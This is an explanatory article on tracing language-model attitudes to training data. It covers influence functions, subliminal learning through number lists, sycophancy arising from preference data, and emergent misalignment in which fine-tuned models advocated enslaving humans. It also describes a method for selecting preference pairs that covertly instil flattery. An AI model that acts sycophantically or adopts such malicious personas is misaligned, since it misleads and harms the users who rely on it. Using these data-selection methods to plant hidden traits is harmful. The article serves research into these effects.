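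Grouping documents produces effects that stand out from the random variation between training runs, and it also lets researchers compare whole sources. In one dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, Koh and colleagues found that a worker's estimated influence was unrelated to how many examples the worker had contributed. If the same is true of news outlets, the number of articles from an outlet is a poor guide to its influence.

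The main drawback is that researchers must choose the groups, and a bad choice hides the effect. Suppose the 10,000 essays come from 20 newspapers, 500 from each. Removing any one newspaper's essays lowers the score by only 0.0003, so every newspaper looks irrelevant. Grouping the essays by argument would reveal the full effect, but it requires a filter that recognises the argument. If the filter misses 5% of the essays, the 500 left in the training data keep the score at 0.5.

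Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for overlap:

effect of removing a group = sum of single effects + (1 / 2N²) × sum of κ(a, b) over all pairs

N is the number of training examples, and κ(a, b) measures the extent to which examples a and b shift the model in directions that have similar effects on the quantity being explained. On six small models, the correction improved the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67 for groups of similar examples.

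The correction would help little with the rent-cap essays. If each essay shifts the parameters equally far, the predicted fall in the score increases only from 0.006 to 0.012, while the true fall is 0.594. The formula uses only the slope and curvature at the finished model, and with 10,000 essays the score has levelled off, so both are close to zero.

Lists of top-ranked documents are also less useful because high-scoring examples tend to resemble each other. A list of the ten most influential documents may contain ten versions of one essay. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Penalising overlap between the chosen examples raised the average to 66.9.

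Olmo 3's sycophancy is a real example of redundancy in training data. Blank and colleagues reproduced it with about 75,000 random pairs from the half of the preference data that two Qwen models had written. They conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the whole set without reducing the sycophancy. But it matters which pairs remain, because training on only the other half, in which the replies came from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Grouping the pairs by the models that wrote them therefore located much of the cause.

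### Learning a construction from related ones

A text can also affect an answer without making the relevant argument. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, showed something similar for grammar. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained some small models on a corpus of 100 million words and others on the same corpus after removing the 2,448 examples they had detected.

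To pass a test item, a model had to rate the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as one with the adjective and number swapped. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of items, and models trained without the construction still passed 47%. Examples missed by the filter probably don't explain the 47%, because the results hardly changed when the researchers left 300 examples of a faulty word order in the corpus to imitate an imperfect filter.

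They then also removed related phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time". This made the models give the unseen construction a 36.5% lower probability on average, while removing a larger amount of random text lowered it less. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine", which look more like the unseen construction, had almost no effect, so resemblance was a poor guide to which text the models had learned from.

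A model might extend an opinion to a new subject much as it extends a grammatical pattern to new phrases. For example, a model that has never trained on a text about rent caps might oppose them because it has learned from texts about bread and fuel that price controls cause shortages. A search of its corpus for "rent" would not find those texts. However, opinions may extend less regularly than grammatical patterns, since plenty of people oppose price controls on bread but support them on housing.

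Even for grammar, the evidence is mixed. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed four constructions from a larger corpus, accuracy on three of them fell to about chance. They also cite Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented words into training text and found that models learned a word's grammar from sentences that showed it directly, but not from sentences that only implied it. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether the models in filtered-corpus studies generalised or just picked up word patterns left in the text.

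The experiment by Tice and colleagues provides more direct evidence about attitudes. Adding training documents about AI systems behaving well in some situations also changed the model's choices in situations that none of the added documents described.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, the training text has no visible connection to the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it on open-weight models:

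1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

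The student often names cats. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but appeared for only four animals in an open-weight Qwen model.

The teacher and student normally have to share a base model for a trait to pass between them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with traits hidden in preference data, which can pass to different models. One proposed explanation for the shared-base requirement is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so making certain numbers more probable also makes "cat" more probable. Another model would have different entanglements, so the same numbers might not make "cat" more probable there.

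Even with a shared base, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students with adapters of different sizes and found that the effect peaked at a medium size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. The share of replies naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the default Qwen prompt was present in both training and testing, but the same student named wolves in only 12.9% of replies when tested without a system prompt.

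Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of adapter training. Their evidence supports this for the open-weight models they tested, but it can't show whether the same is true of the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The conditions for this kind of transfer make it unlikely that Gemini's opinions reached Olmo 3 through the mathematical reasoning in its midtraining data. Olmo doesn't share a base model with Gemini, and midtraining changes all the parameters. These experiments also concern favourite animals, trees and bands, so the findings may not apply to views on policy.

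### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Preference data can pass on traits without a shared base model. Logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), chooses pairs that will do this. It asks how much an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, would change the probability a model gives to each reply:

shift = ln(probability with the instruction) − ln(probability without it)

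weight of a pair = (shift of chosen reply − shift of rejected reply) / combined length

If the instruction raises the log probability of the chosen reply by 2 and that of the rejected reply by 0.5, and the replies have 300 tokens in total, the weight is (2 − 0.5) / 300, or 0.005. The replies themselves may contain no flattery. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports selecting 25,000 pairs this way from a pool of 740,000. Training on the selected pairs made several different models more sycophantic than training on random pairs.

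Scoring pairs individually therefore works on some datasets. But when Blank and colleagues applied the method to the Qwen-written half of Olmo 3's preference data, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3% more than training on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo's own training settings, sycophancy did not differ between the two sets.

The chosen replies did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones, which also rules out the simplest explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen reply in just 10.6% of cases. On this measure, training on the pairs should have taught the model to disagree with mistaken users.

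The best predictor was a property of the models that wrote the replies. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on replies from different pairs of models and compared each version's sycophancy with

ln(sycophancy rate of the model behind the chosen replies / rate of the model behind the rejected ones)

This ratio explained 76% of the variation. In Olmo's original data, the larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. However, larger models were generally more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or ability.

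*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of preference data rated by people and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper describes the pressure towards agreement as localised, so researchers may be able to trace some of it in these datasets to particular kinds of preference pair.

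### A persona from pretraining

Emergent misalignment, the general bad behavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning, may have some of its sources in pretraining. Betley and colleagues (2025) first reported it after fine-tuning a model on computer code with security flaws. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, according to the summary in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026).

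Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the replies were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good answers from the same field. The harmful answers as a group therefore caused the misalignment.

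One explanation is that a model learns to represent various personas in pretraining, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens the malicious ones. To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened them individually in models without it. In the largest Gemma model, strengthening a feature normally active on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant produced misaligned replies 62% of the time. Strengthening other features produced something closer to political and moral opinions, including prescriptive statements about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. Randomly chosen features had almost no such effect.

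The researchers next looked for pretraining text that activates these features. The four models' training data isn't public, so they used one million web pages from Dolma 3 as a stand-in and ranked the pages by each feature's average activation. The top pages included stories about villains and accounts of domination and control. Many were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. Features for sarcasm activated on pages about many subjects that shared only a mocking tone, so a search by topic would miss those pages.

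Finally, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. They also had GPT-4o mini write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages. The table shows the share of misaligned replies after training on 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate.

| Fine-tuning text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, tidied up | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| New pairs based on the retrieved pages | 6.3% | 10.4% |
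| New pairs based on random pages | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written pages mainly made the models incoherent, affecting 73% of Gemma 2's replies and 32% of Gemma 3's. The question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4o mini worked better. Pairs based on the retrieved pages had more effect than pairs based on random ones, so the pages' content had some effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of GPT-4o mini's wording.

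The failure of the original pages is weak evidence about their role in pretraining, because a web page is an odd reply for an assistant to give and fine-tuning a finished model differs from training one from the start. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their link between pages and features is a correlation. A direct test would add or remove such pages during pretraining, which they couldn't afford.

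They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of creating a new one. If so, the attitude depends on both sets of documents. Suppose that 20% of replies are misaligned when a model has trained on both the villain stories and the harmful medical advice, and none are if either is missing. Removing either set lowers the rate by 20 points, so the separate effects add up to 40 points, twice the total. When documents are redundant, the separate effects add up to less than the total. Researchers can't divide the opinion among documents in either case by adding up what each removal does.

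### Does the opinion come from the model or the data?

One reading of these cases is that such opinions come from the model and not from its data. The model does matter, since Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. The training method also matters, since supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies in Olmo 3's preference data increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

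But the data also mattered in both cases. Swapping the labels on preference pairs nearly eliminated sycophancy, and replacing harmful answers with good ones nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. Under the counterfactual definition, the data therefore caused these behaviors, even though the same data might affect another model differently.

The evidence better supports the view that training data causes these opinions, but in a way that current methods can't trace to individual documents. Tracing fails for different reasons in different cases. In Nautiyal's experiment, specific replies strengthened the planted habit, but gradient scores couldn't reliably identify them. A better method might be able to. With 10,000 interchangeable essays, no method can find a single responsible essay, because each essay's individual effect is close to zero.

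Subliminal learning can be traced to specific tokens to some extent. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends on the tokens where the teacher and student make different predictions, and that excluding those tokens from training eliminates it. A list of those tokens would consist of digits, though, so a reader could not tell from it that the student had come to prefer cats.

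If researchers explain every failed search by saying that the influence is spread across many documents, no search can count against the claim that the data is responsible. They can test the claim by using it to predict what a change to the data will do. Blank and colleagues made such a prediction based on the sycophancy of the models that wrote the replies.

Researchers can also describe what a dataset teaches as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that searches for the instruction under which a model best fits a set of preference pairs. The paper reports that SALVE detects the traits that logit-linear selection had built into the data. If SALVE returned an instruction to favour rent caps, researchers could swap the chosen and rejected replies, retrain the model and check whether its stance on rent caps reversed.
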